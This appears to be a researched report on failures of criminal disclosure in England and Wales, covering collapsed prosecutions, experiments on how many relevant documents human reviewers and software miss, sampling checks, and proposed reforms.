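In an earlier report, *Review into the disclosure handling in the case of R v Mouncher*, the chief inspector of HMCPSI, Fuller (2013), says the documents were found five weeks after the trial ended, in an office within the Major Incident Room, the investigation's base. Horwell says they were found outside that room after seven weeks. The seven-week figure fits the dates better.

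The 2010 note was probably about another document. Horwell identified that document as the Jones Briefing Paper, a 22-page summary or schedule of material held by the force's professional standards department. The paper was sensitive, the police had no written policy on how to handle such papers, and someone probably destroyed a printed copy because of a misunderstanding. Horwell saw nothing to gain from destroying it, since the department would still have had a digital version.

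The police evidently had no reliable record of where D7447 and D7448 were, and they had never registered the briefing paper. Together, these gaps made it look as if a senior policeman had destroyed evidence in a trial about police corruption. If the police had numbered the paper and recorded its destruction, prosecutors might have worked out within hours what the note referred to.

Horwell had no doubt that the trial would have collapsed anyway if the full facts had been known, because earlier disclosure failures had already brought it to a "knife's edge". In one serious failure, the defence did not receive notes of police and CPS contacts with key witnesses until the third month of the trial. For some of those meetings, there were no notes.

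### More readers applying the same test

The Cardiff case involved about a million pages. At a minute a page, one person would need about ten years to read them. Fuller criticises the CPS for not making realistic decisions about resources at the start. More people might have prevented some of the small errors. The prosecution corrected many of these errors during the trial, but together they helped the defence undermine confidence in disclosure.

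But the prosecution had already reviewed all its unused material a second time, including items it had first dismissed as irrelevant. A bigger problem was that its lawyers had at first applied the disclosure test too narrowly, and held back some material that could help a defence they thought the defendants would be unwise to run. More reviewers with the same instructions would have held back the same documents.

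The quality assurance also concentrated on the wrong people, the police disclosure officers, who made mistakes in a very small proportion of their decisions. The barrister who advised them was inexperienced, as he told the inspectors, and nobody supervised his work closely enough. The officers sent him many items they thought relevant and potentially disclosable, and he decided that some were not even relevant.

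### The argument that resources come first

Several people who knew the Unaoil case or the SFO well put more weight on resources. Calvert-Smith told MPs that cases of this size suffered from "an endemic lack of resources", and that disclosure always came last because teams gathered their evidence first. Rogers said that the Unaoil team had worked until well past midnight most days in the run-up to the appeal, and that most of its members had other cases too. Michelle Crotty of the SFO said that 20 to 25 per cent of its posts were permanently vacant. Altman had reached a similar view of the Serco case.

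On this view, a staff shortage makes every other weakness worse, because tired staff write fewer notes, chase colleagues less often and don't revisit old decisions. Spotlight on Corruption's *Triple whammy for the Serious Fraud Office as Unaoil bribery conviction overturned* (2022) also presents the Unaoil and Serco reviews as evidence of a major shortfall. De Jersey and Davies add that the government was asking departments, including the SFO, to forecast the effects of cutting their staff by 20 to 40 per cent.

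James Daly, an MP and solicitor, said that every panel he had questioned since 2019 had blamed resources, but that these reviews described failures in basic procedures. Rogers agreed that better processes, such as quality assurance, would make resources stretch further.

A lack of resources explains the late schedules and careless summaries well, but not why nobody acted on the lawyers' warnings. The lawyers found time to raise the need for records in writing at least four times between October 2018 and January 2019, but they lacked the authority to make Davis hand over his notes. Calvert-Smith says the SFO had committed more resources to the case by the time of the appeal, yet it still released the 650 pages only when the court ordered it. Only one of his eleven recommendations is mainly about staffing cases, and most of the others cover records, supervision and ways for staff to raise concerns.

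A vacancy in the post of SFO general counsel probably did a great deal of harm. The general counsel stepped down in November 2018, and his successor, Sara Lawson, did not start until May 2019. He said nobody had ever told him about Tinsley, and she learned of the contacts only from the defence's request in September 2019. Within days she ordered staff to stop dealing with Tinsley, but Al Jarah had already pleaded guilty.

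## Experiments on how much document reviewers miss

A collapsed trial shows that reviewers missed something, but not how often this happens. Researchers have measured the rate by having people review the same documents again and comparing the results. Most of the experiments come from American civil litigation and government investigations, where lawyers must hand over documents that are "responsive", meaning relevant to what the other side has asked for. Reviewers applying the disclosure test must also see how an item could help the defence, so the error rates below may not apply to them exactly.

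Besides recall, researchers report precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant. A search can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Lawyers who believed they had found 75 per cent

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested searches made for two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The collection held nearly 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches on an IBM program called STAIRS. The lawyers could ask for as many further searches as they liked, and work on a request ended only when a lawyer confirmed in writing that, in their judgement, the search had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

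Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. Across the 40 requests measured, average recall was 20 per cent, and only one search reached the 75 per cent target. These figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts may have held more relevant documents.

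The lawyers could not easily tell how much they had missed, because they saw only what the searches returned, and on average 79 per cent of that was relevant. If a search returns 100 documents, 79 of them relevant, and recall is 20 per cent, another 316 relevant documents are still in the collection, but the 100 returned look like a good result. The G4S team's faulty searches also returned plausible results. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, cite a later experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51 to 60 per cent of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7 per cent.

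Recall was low mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawsuit concerned an accident. People who were critical of what had happened called it an "accident", while those who had been involved, and might be to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. A search for "accident" would therefore tend to miss documents from the people whose conduct was in question. In another search, Blair and Maron found four other names for a device called "trap correction", including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

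Large collections make this worse. A search for one common word could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers required several words to appear in the same document. If each of five words appears in 70 per cent of the relevant documents, independently of the others, a search requiring all five finds only 17 per cent of those documents.

Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, disputed the conclusion. According to Grossman and Cormack, he argued that the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their searches or using the program's ranking feature, and accepting more irrelevant results. Even if he was right about the software, the lawyers had no reason to try this because they thought they had already reached their target. The test covered only one lawsuit and one program, which is now very old, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to modern search. The gap between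 what the lawyers believed they had found and what they had actually found is more likely to persist, because people still see only the documents a search returns.

### Two teams reread the same 5,000 documents

Reading every document avoids having to guess the right words, but readers often disagree about what is relevant. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) studied a review that the telephone company Verizon had carried out for the US Department of Justice when it bought a rival, MCI. It took 225 lawyers about four months to review 1.6 million documents, at a cost of $13.6 million.

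About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. The original lawyers had marked 488 of them as responsive. Team A marked 238 of those 488, and Team B marked 263. Team A also marked 971 documents that the original lawyers had rejected, and Team B marked 1,175.

Team A agreed with the original lawyers on 76 per cent of the sample, but rejecting all 5,000 documents unread would have produced 90 per cent agreement, because most were irrelevant. A better measure is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of 28 per cent between Teams A and B, and about 16 per cent between each team and the original review.

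These figures do not show who was right. Oot, a senior litigator at Verizon and an author of the study, made the final decision on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. Recall depends heavily on whether his decisions or the original ones count as correct.

| Reviewers | Recall if the original review is correct | Recall if the settled decisions are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 49% | 77% |
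| Team B | 54% | 84% |
| Original lawyers | 100% by definition | 23% |

The last column favours the two teams, because any document that both of them rejected counts as irrelevant. It may also be unfair to the original lawyers, who marked only 10 per cent of the sample as responsive, compared with 24 per cent for Team A and 29 per cent for Team B. The lawyers may have interpreted the request more narrowly. If so, much of the gap is due to different instructions or assumptions rather than carelessness.

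Roitblat and colleagues also tested two commercial software systems, which matched the original decisions at least as well as the two teams did. One system was trained partly on the teams' settled decisions, and both systems are long out of date.

### Technology-assisted review against human readers

In technology-assisted review, a person marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to estimate how likely each of the others is to be relevant. The person then reviews the most likely ones first, and the software updates its estimates after each round. The review stops when few relevant documents are appearing, so nobody reads the remaining ones.

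Grossman and Cormack compared this kind of review with ordinary reading, using data from a 2009 exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organised. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, and lawyers wrote mock requests for documents. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo handled four requests with learning software first developed to filter spam. A company called H5 handled a fifth request using many very precise searches instead.

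The Waterloo team spent about 118 hours on its four requests. At its slower pace of 22 seconds per document, reading the whole collection for one request would have taken about 5,100 hours. The law students and professional review lawyers in the comparison had read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used that sample to estimate how these reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

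Average recall was 77 per cent for the technology-assisted reviews and 59 per cent for the human readers, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in precision was much clearer, with 85 per cent for the technology-assisted reviews and 32 per cent for the human readers. The human readers' recall ranged from 25 per cent on a request about financial forecasts to 80 per cent on one about a type of transaction.

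Grossman and Cormack then examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged 65 per cent of the misses to be plain errors. For example, a reviewer on a request about destroying documents had rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am. In another 31 per cent, the reviewer had apparently misunderstood what the request covered. Informed people could reasonably disagree about only 4 per cent of the documents.

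That last figure is probably too low. Grossman and Cormack classified the errors themselves, and they looked only at documents that the technology-assisted review had found and the senior lawyer in charge of the request had ruled relevant. This excluded borderline documents on which the senior lawyer sided with the reviewers. They had also chosen the two of eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat human readers. The study shows that good technology-assisted review could match careful reading with far less work, but not that the typical product did.

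### Language models on legal documents in 2025 and 2026

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argued in *Humans Against the Machines* that human lawyers were better reviewers than software. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the article contained a material error. They added that when people screen the documents software has selected, precision rises but recall falls.

In June 2026 Keeling and three colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a test in which a language model found more of the responsive documents than human reviewers did. Robinson (2026) describes the design in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. One lawyer spent about 18 hours writing 43 versions of the instructions for Relativity aiR, a review tool that uses a language model, and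 then ran the tool once on the whole collection. Separately, 24 contract reviewers spent about 1,123 hours reading 34,409 documents in an order set by older machine-learning software, and later read the rest. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive. The language model had found 64 of the 73, or 88 per cent, and the human review had found 47, or 64 per cent.

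Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two figures measured different tasks. The contract reviewers could reject documents the older software had selected, but nobody could overrule the language model. When Cormack and Grossman gave the reviewers the final say in both cases, recall was 64 per cent with the older software and 59.5 per cent with the language model. When they ignored the reviewers' decisions and accepted everything each program had selected, recall was 97 per cent with the older software and 88 per cent with the language model.

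So the older software passed about 71 of the expert's 73 documents to reviewers, who rejected about 24 of them. Finding 71 is unimpressive, because the software had selected three-quarters of the collection. But most of the documents that the human review missed were missed by people who had read them, as happened with the Serco minute, and better searching would not have recovered them.

The language model still saved a lot of reading. Its precision was 29 per cent, which implies that it selected about 10,000 documents and that the expert would have rejected about 7,000 of them. Reading all 10,000 at a minute each would take 168 hours, far less than the contract reviewers spent. Cormack and Grossman found that one of their own older methods did about as well after learning from only 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. They have an interest in that result, and Redgrave has kept its instructions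 to the model confidential. The comparison also covered only one case, about a scandal that the model may have known from news coverage.

Other recent tests are further from criminal disclosure. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models and people checked lawyers' invoices against billing rules. On individual invoice lines, the best models scored 81 per cent on a measure that combines recall and precision, against 43 per cent for the best group of people. All the authors worked for Onit, which has a commercial interest in such software. Billing rules are also much more definite than the question of what might help a defendant.

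*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with language models at choosing research papers for a literature review. Two human methods and two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each found 82 to 83 per cent of the relevant papers, and each kept a little under half of all the papers. The true share of relevant papers found may have been lower, because nobody had checked all the rejected papers. The paper recommends supervising the models rather than letting them exclude papers alone.

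In November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced tools for legal review, including help with deciding which documents are legally privileged. The announcement gave no error rate for these privilege decisions, according to *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026).

### Fatigue, rarity and disagreement

These studies contain very little direct evidence about fatigue, which people often blame for missed documents. Verizon's review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and Roitblat and colleagues wrote that the long hours had "almost certainly" made the lawyers tired and inattentive, but they did not measure either effect. Grossman and Cormack list fatigue as one possible reason for the plain errors, alongside poor comprehension and data entry mistakes. None of the three main studies reports how accuracy changed with hours worked or documents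 read.

The nearest thing to a test of fatigue is Roitblat and colleagues' comparison of Verizon's lawyers with volunteers in an earlier exercise. The volunteers worked for about 21 hours each at their own pace, whereas the lawyers spent hundreds of hours under time pressure. Reviewers agreed with one another about equally often in both exercises. This is weak evidence against a large effect of fatigue, because the documents and requests were different and the volunteers' agreement was measured on a mixture with far more relevant documents.

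Even rested reviewers could miss a larger share of relevant documents when those documents are rare. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of relevant documents and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others. In a batch of 10,000 with 1,000 relevant documents, the reviewer marks 1,250, of which 64 per cent are relevant. If only ten are relevant, the same reviewer marks about 508, of which eight are relevant. After so many false alarms, the reviewer may start to require stronger evidence before marking a document, and then miss more of the ten.

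OrcaTec (2011), Roitblat's company, therefore listed the proportion of relevant documents among the factors that affect a reviewer's decisions. Grossman and Cormack cite psychological experiments in which people searching images made far more errors when targets were rare. They suspected that their human readers would have done worse on the full Enron collection, which had a lower share of relevant documents than the sample. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and reading emails is quite different from searching images.

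The evidence for disagreement is much stronger. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on the same documents, found little agreement, and could not say that any group was clearly best. Individual reviewers can also be inconsistent. Cormack and Grossman report that when a state archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his decisions ranged from 60 to 81 per cent, depending on the question. Blair and Maron's two lawyers, however, were almost perfectly consistent when they saw documents again, perhaps because they knew the case so well and were judging their own requests.

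A reviewer who disagrees with others can look careless when the problem is the instructions. In the Redgrave test, the contract reviewers rejected a third of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of the documents that they accepted. Some of these disagreements must be due to mistakes, but nobody has published a breakdown of them like the one for the Enron emails.

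An experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers would agree in advance on which documents are relevant, hide them at random points in reviewers' queues, and compare how many each reviewer finds early and late in the day. Some reviewers would get queues with many relevant documents and others would get queues with few. Data from ordinary technology-assisted review cannot be used to separate the causes, because the software shows the most promising documents first, so relevant documents have become rare by the time reviewers are tired.

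### Testing a discarded pile

A review team can estimate how much it has missed by reading a random sample of the documents it set aside. If a fraction *p* of those documents matter, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none that matter is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a sample of 1,500 contains none that matter, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3/1,500, or 0.2 per cent, of the documents it set aside matter.

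0.2 per cent of five million documents is 10,000. If the search had found 5,000 documents that mattered, its recall could be as low as 33 per cent. The pile may contain far fewer that matter, or none, but the sample cannot show this. The table gives the limits for larger and smaller samples from the same pile, assuming that each contains nothing that matters and that reading takes a minute per document.

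| Sample size | Upper limit on the share that matters | Upper limit in a pile of five million | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50,000 | 5 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 100 | 2,500 hours |

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every document in the sample that matters. If the reader recognises only 60 per cent, about the average recall of the human readers in the Enron exercise, the limit for a clean sample of 1,500 rises from 10,000 documents to nearly 17,000. Someone who knows the defence case should therefore read the sample, and having two people read it separately would be better.

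Blair and Maron faced the same difficulty with rare documents. For most requests, less than 2 per cent of their collection was relevant, so a manageable sample of the whole would have contained too few relevant documents to give a reliable figure. They therefore sampled the parts where they expected to find relevant documents. A disclosure team could do the same with a key witness's emails, or with documents that the software ranked just below its cut-off. Such a sample is far more likely than a random one to turn up a missed document. But if it turned up none, the team would learn little about the rest of the collection, so they would need a random sample as well.

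Estimated recall also depends on which documents the team samples. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron reports that the human review in the Redgrave test passed its own quality check with an estimated recall of 100 per cent. For that check, the team followed standard practice and sampled the documents it had set aside. The expert estimated recall at 64 per cent from a random sample of the whole collection. Cameron says the estimates differ because the standard check cannot detect a relevant document that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected. The software also learns from that rejection, so it may rank similar documents lower.

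A sample of the whole collection covers both the documents that reviewers rejected and those they never opened. This worked fairly well in the Redgrave test because 7.3 per cent of the documents were responsive. Even so, the 95 per cent range for the human review's recall ran from 52 to 75 per cent. If only one document in a thousand had been responsive, the expert would have expected to find just one in the sample of 1,000, too few to estimate recall. For rare material, the team would do better to sample the rejected and unread documents separately and have someone other than the original reviewers judge both samples.

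The person judging the sample can be wrong too. After the Redgrave test, the expert saw the language model's reasons for selecting documents that he had rejected. According to Cameron, the expert changed his mind about ten of them and moved six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 12 per cent of the responsive documents in the sample. But the model's reasons may have been persuasive without being correct, and no second expert checked. Nor did anyone test whether similar arguments could have led him to reject documents he had accepted.

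## Reforms in England and Wales and the evidence that they worked

Nearly every collapse led to a review, and almost all the reviews made recommendations. After the Allan case, the police and the CPS published a National Disclosure Improvement Plan in 2018, and in 2020 the government revised the Code and the Attorney General's guidelines. Altman made 18 recommendations to the SFO in 2022, HMCPSI made six in 2024, and Fisher made 45 to the government in 2025. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, made ten more on disclosure in February 2026.

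An agency can carry out a recommendation in full without improving disclosure. For example, a police force could train every officer, and some could still misjudge documents. The table therefore separates what agencies have adopted from what is known about the results.

| Reform | Adopted? | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|
| Training and specialist officers | Yes, but standards vary | In 2025 some officers were still unsure of the disclosure test |
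| Agreeing lines of enquiry early | Encouraged but not compulsory | Few defence lawyers claim the payment for early work |
| Disclosure management documents | Yes, in CPS Crown Court cases and at the SFO | Courts and lawyers can overlook them at the first main hearing |
| Independent case assurance | Agreed at the SFO, before charge | Inspectors interviewed staff but examined no case files |
| New review software | Yes at the SFO, and promised more widely | A second fault emerged in the SFO's old software |
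| Lighter scheduling | Partly, with pilots under way | Early signs that it saves time |
| Judge-led planning of heavy cases | No, but the government is exploring a pilot | None yet |

### Training and specialist officers

The joint reviewers of the Allan case had recommended training for all police officers. Seven years later, Fisher held over 80 meetings with more than 200 people and heard repeatedly that agencies placed too little value on disclosure work. Some officers still did not know whether the disclosure test was objective. Training had not taught them this basic point of law, though standards might have been even lower without it.

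In January 2026 the police and the CPS issued a crib sheet on the test. According to the Home Office, police chiefs have also begun a "disclosure health check", which includes how many officers use the sheet and what they think of it. Officers could like the sheet and still misjudge documents, so a better check would be to give the same 20 sample items to two groups of officers, one with the sheet and one without, and compare their answers.

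Fisher also wanted a qualification for senior disclosure officers, to keep experienced people in the job. The government declined to create one for all agencies because police had warned that it could be expensive and put some people off. It will look at training modules instead. HMCPSI (2026) reports that the SFO has tried to make the role more attractive with extra pay, support and development opportunities. The inspectors did not cover this in their follow-up inspection, so they did not check whether more people now volunteer.

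### Early conversations and management documents

Fisher proposed that investigators and prosecutors speak before charge in every case except motoring offences, to agree a disclosure strategy and reasonable lines of enquiry. In heavy cases they would meet at least quarterly. The Home Office rejected compulsory meetings because of the number of cases. It will expect conversations only in some cases where a not guilty plea is likely, and will let investigators and prosecutors judge when to talk.

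That is sensible for a simple theft. But compulsory meetings are most useful in cases like Allan's, where the officer and the prosecutor would probably have decided they had nothing to discuss, because neither knew anything was wrong.

Early conversations with the defence have been harder to arrange. Since 2021, defence lawyers have been able to claim legal aid for work with investigators before charge, but the Home Office acknowledges that few do. Other defendants have been as cautious as those in Balli, who suggested no search terms for disclosure.

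Disclosure management documents are more firmly established. CPS guidance requires one in every Crown Court case, and the SFO uses them routinely. Practitioners told the government that they can be overlooked at the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the judge is supposed to sort out disclosure issues. Fisher wanted prosecutors to serve the document at least seven days before the hearing. The government favours piloting this first, partly because it fears a fixed deadline would lead to worse documents.

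The G4S team shared its search terms in such a document, but nobody spotted the punctuation fault for nearly two years. Fisher therefore proposed having an officer certify that the team had configured its software correctly and used it competently. The government prefers organisation-wide checks.

Neither would have caught both faults in Autonomy. A check of the whole system might have found that it was not unpacking some container files. It would have missed the punctuation fault, because the software was working as designed and the mistake was in one team's search terms. An officer who didn't know the punctuation rule would have signed the certificate in good faith. A more convincing check would be to plant ten test documents in the collection, some with awkward punctuation and some inside container files, and report how many the team's search found.

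### What the SFO did after Altman

The SFO accepted all 18 of Altman's recommendations. It reported that it had delivered ten by November 2022 and was on track in May 2023 to deliver the rest. But it refused to raise reviewers' pay, although Altman had told MPs that reviewers were underpaid. In 2024 HMCPSI recommended that the government give the SFO enough long-term funding to compete for experienced people. The inspectors could not follow this up because government funding is outside their remit.

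HMCPSI (2023) applied a stricter standard when it followed up its 2019 inspection of how SFO cases progressed. It found clear progress on the four remaining recommendations but rated them only partially met, because it could not yet conclude that the changes were part of normal practice. It praised Osofsky's determination and noted that some of the behaviour that needed to change had formed over many years.

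Two large prosecutions have collapsed since the SFO began these reforms, G4S in March 2023 and London Mining in February 2026. Neither is a fair test of the reforms, because some of the damage in both cases dated from years earlier. In the London Mining case, the Law Gazette reports, the SFO told the defence at the end of 2025 that it had left more than 40 container files, holding 600,000 items, unprocessed. Better training would not have helped reviewers read these files, because they were not on the system. Reading the items at a minute each would take 10,000 hours, or about 19 people working full time for four months, and the trial was due in April.

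The fault came to light before the trial, which could count as progress, since in the Serco case this happened in the trial's fourth week. But it is unclear who found the fault. Luxton wrote that the SFO did, whereas the Law Gazette credits the defence team led by Hickman & Rose. If the defence found it, the case is little evidence that the SFO's new checks work.

The SFO finished its review of 66 old convictions in March 2026 and found nothing that cast doubt on them, according to HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report* (2026). Luxton said the SFO had contacted every defendant it could to explain the review and its findings.

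Replacing Autonomy removed the known faults from new cases, but the defence solicitor Houssemayne du Boulay thinks this misses the point. Hickman & Rose's *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay addresses SFO disclosure problems in Law Society Gazette* quotes him comparing the change to losing files behind a cabinet and buying new cabinets. "The software was never the problem," he wrote. That goes too far, since software with an awkward punctuation rule makes mistakes more likely. But he is right that new software has its own faults and that the SFO needs people to look for them. It is modestly encouraging that its staff spotted the encoding error in Axcelerate.

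### A second look from outside the team

After the G4S collapse, HMCPSI recommended that someone independent of the case team review disclosure in every SFO case after charge. The SFO accepted this but then concluded that court timetables and the deadline for initial disclosure left too little time after charge. In November 2024 HMCPSI agreed that the review could take place before charge instead. A review before charge helps with early mistakes in strategy, but many mistakes come later. Six months after the charges, the G4S team produced its schedule listing a whole case drive as one item, so a reviewer working before charge could not have seen it. The SFO also plans some independent reviews after charge, and HMCPSI decided to look at these in 2026 because of the London Mining collapse.

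For that inspection, HMCPSI chose three of its six recommendations: the template for disclosure management documents, the independent review, and the handling of legally privileged material. The inspectors planned interviews, focus groups and a limited look at the SFO's handbook, but would not request documents or examine case files. They could therefore find out whether staff knew about the reviews and said they used them, but not whether the reviews caught mistakes. They also relied largely on what SFO staff told them, as the SFO's managers had in the G4S case.

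The result on privilege appears to be poor. An oversight body, presumably HMCPSI, criticised the SFO's tracking of privileged material and, Law360 reports, its dependence on outside lawyers to know what is privileged. The SFO had apparently not solved this problem two years after accepting the recommendation. This finding doesn't settle whether the independent reviews work, but the SFO could help people judge that by publishing how many mistakes the reviewers found and how many came to light later in the same cases.

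### Fisher's 45 recommendations

Fisher thought the structure of the 1996 Act was broadly sound and most problems arose in applying it, so he concentrated on the Code, court procedure, training and technology. The government accepted 35 of his 45 recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). But in its response, the Home Office agrees to only about a dozen without changes, conditions or a pilot first.

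The firmest promise is about review software. The amended Code will confirm that officers may leave some items unread, and that technology can help them find relevant material and identify what may meet the disclosure test. Technology can also help prosecutors review large amounts of that material. Officers have used search terms for twenty years, so the change partly confirms existing practice, but it also covers newer tools that rank or summarise documents.

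Fisher wanted a working group to agree how to measure the accuracy of these tools. The government accepted the aim and will start by mapping existing groups. It also plans a protocol on testing and record-keeping for AI, and will spend £115 million over three years on AI and automation for the police. Police could therefore be using the new tools widely before anyone has agreed how accurate the tools need to be.

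The government will also allow schedules made from metadata, like the information the Balli team gave the defence, alongside written descriptions and block listing. Fisher called it "archaic" to expect officers to write a detailed description of every relevant item. Metadata schedules could save a lot of work, since describing the 62,000 documents on the G4S schedules at four minutes each would take over 4,100 hours.

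A metadata schedule might even have worked better in the Serco case. If the missing minute had a file name such as "Home Affairs board minutes", the defence would have learned more from the name than from three vague descriptions. But a scanned document called "scan0047" would still be hard to identify. Leveson recommended using AI to write fuller descriptions, and the government will test this in pilots. The main risk is that a summary of a long document leaves out the one sentence that helps the defence.

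An earlier reform created unexpected work. In 2020 the government introduced the presumption in favour of disclosing crime reports and similar items as a safeguard, but the Home Office now says it accounts for much of the work of redacting personal details. Leveson recommended abolishing it. Pilots of simpler approaches are under way in the South East and in Merseyside and Cheshire. Early signs are that the Merseyside and Cheshire pilot saves police and prosecutors time.

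The government has declined to abolish the presumption for now, because officers might overlook material that the defence should have. This caution seems right, since a pilot that measures only time will nearly always make doing less look better. To find out whether the simpler approach is safe, someone would have to review a sample of the pilot's files in full and count the disclosable items that officers had left out.

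### Judge-led planning of heavy cases

Fisher's most ambitious proposal is an "Intensive Disclosure Regime" for the most serious or complex Crown Court cases. A judge could place a case in the regime even if the prosecution had not asked for it. The prosecution would then explain in detail how it had set up its software. The defence would have to reply in writing. It would identify the issues for trial as they appeared at that stage, say which search methods it accepted and propose other material to review. The judge would settle disagreements at a hearing attended by the disclosure officer and the senior barristers. A defendant who refused to take part would risk adverse consequences.

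If a judge had settled the search terms at the start of the G4S case, there might have been much less delay after the defence statements. The Balli defendants were free to ignore the SFO's invitations to suggest search terms, which Fisher's regime would not have allowed.

The hearing would be less useful against technical faults. When the G4S defence team proposed search terms, they at first had the same punctuation fault, according to the Law Gazette. If a judge had approved a list of surnames, everyone in court would have agreed to a search that didn't work. The regime would also disadvantage defendants, who would have to reveal their arguments before seeing much of the prosecution's unused material.

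The government has committed only to exploring a pilot. It will also look at similar measures already in use at Southwark Crown Court, where the Serco trial took place.

### A person must make the decision

Ministers say that people, not software, will still decide whether a document meets the disclosure test. The Home Office describes technology as an aid, "not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment", and says that people must oversee any tool that drafts schedules.

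This rule protects less than it seems to. Eddison-Cook, in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, notes a pattern in British AI policy: people still make the decisions, but machines increasingly select the material they base them on. If the software finds 80 per cent of the disclosable documents, a prosecutor can follow the rule, read everything selected and judge every document correctly, and the defence will still not receive the other 20 per cent, because no person made any decision about them.

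The same was already true of search terms, and a good modern tool may well miss fewer documents than they do. But a defence lawyer can read a list of search terms and suggest more, while it is much harder to see what is wrong with a ranking of a million documents. For the rule to cover what the software leaves out, a person also needs to judge a sample of the documents it rejected.

The government has also not said how much a prosecutor must read for a decision to count as made by a person. Once the Code allows prosecutors to use software to help apply the test to a large volume of material, one prosecutor might read every document while another approves the software's recommendations in batches, and both could say that a person had decided.

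### Giving the defence everything

A more radical reform would give the defence access to all the unused material. Supporters argue that prosecutors are badly placed to recognise what helps a case they are trying to defeat, and that a defendant should not have to trust their selection. In the Allan case, for example, defence counsel found the crucial messages within about a day of receiving the phone download. Open access would probably also have revealed the Serco minute, because Marshall's solicitors were already interested in board papers.

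Fisher rejected the idea on grounds of principle, data protection and cost. The principle is presumably that the state, which has the power to seize evidence, should also have to look for anything in it that points to innocence. Data protection is a problem because the complainant's phone in the Allan case contained very personal messages, and company files are full of other people's private details and privileged legal advice. Somebody would need to check the material before handing it over, and in a large case that work could cancel out any saving for the prosecution.

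The cost would depend on how much the defence had to read. Two defence lawyers would need about 21 years to read the 4 million documents in an average fraud case, so they too would search rather than read everything. They would have a large advantage because defendants usually know what they are looking for, while the prosecution has to look for anything that might support any reasonable defence. For example, a finance manager who remembers an email from the auditors in early March can search one mailbox for one month. If there are 600 emails from that month, reading them all takes ten hours.

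The advantage disappears when the defendant never knew about the helpful document, such as the SFO's notes of its calls with Tinsley. It also helps little when the defendant's lawyer has no time or funding to search. Full access would therefore reduce the overload in some cases and pass it to the defence in others. Prosecutors might also search less carefully, assuming the defence would find anything important. Swift, Kelly and Bhadelia argue in the New Law Journal that the existing system will stay fit for purpose only if the government urgently invests in training and resources.

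Fisher did propose a limited version for cases with one defendant. The prosecution could return material that the defendant had previously owned or been able to access, without listing it on a schedule. It would no longer have to search that material, but it would have to tell the court and the defence if it came across anything that met the disclosure test.

The Home Office refused. Returning the contents of a phone or laptop would usually mean copying everything on it, but the law requires investigators to extract only what they need. About 20,000 devices may already be waiting for analysis at any time. The government also feared that defendants would use the procedure to obtain much broader disclosure. Another objection is that if a defendant overlooked a helpful document among the returned files, no one else would be looking for it.

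Leveson suggested a middle option in which the defence proposes search terms, the judge rules on them, and the prosecution hands over the results. The government accepts the principle but wants more work on timing, cost and how this would apply to AI tools. This seems the most promising of the three ideas because it uses what defendants know without ending the prosecution's own duty to search, but it still depends on the search working properly.

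### The missing data

Fisher looked for figures to test what people had told him, but none were available. He called this a limitation of his review and warned that it would hinder later evaluation of the system, including estimates of how growing volumes of digital material will affect it. There are estimates of how much time police spend on disclosure, but none of how much disclosable material police and prosecutors miss.

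He recommended collecting data on training, the reasons for adjournments, the time officers spend on disclosure and the progress of cases in the intensive regime. The government accepted the need for better data but did not commit to any of these measures. Even if it collected all of this data, the figures would mostly measure activity and delay. They would improve if a reform led reviewers to miss more documents without anyone noticing, because cases would move faster.

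Counting collapsed trials would not work either, at least for the SFO, which has about 40 criminal cases according to HSF Kramer. Suppose that 5 per cent of cases collapse because of disclosure failures and a reform halves that rate. Researchers would need about 900 cases from before the reform and 900 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Collecting that many cases at the SFO would take many decades.

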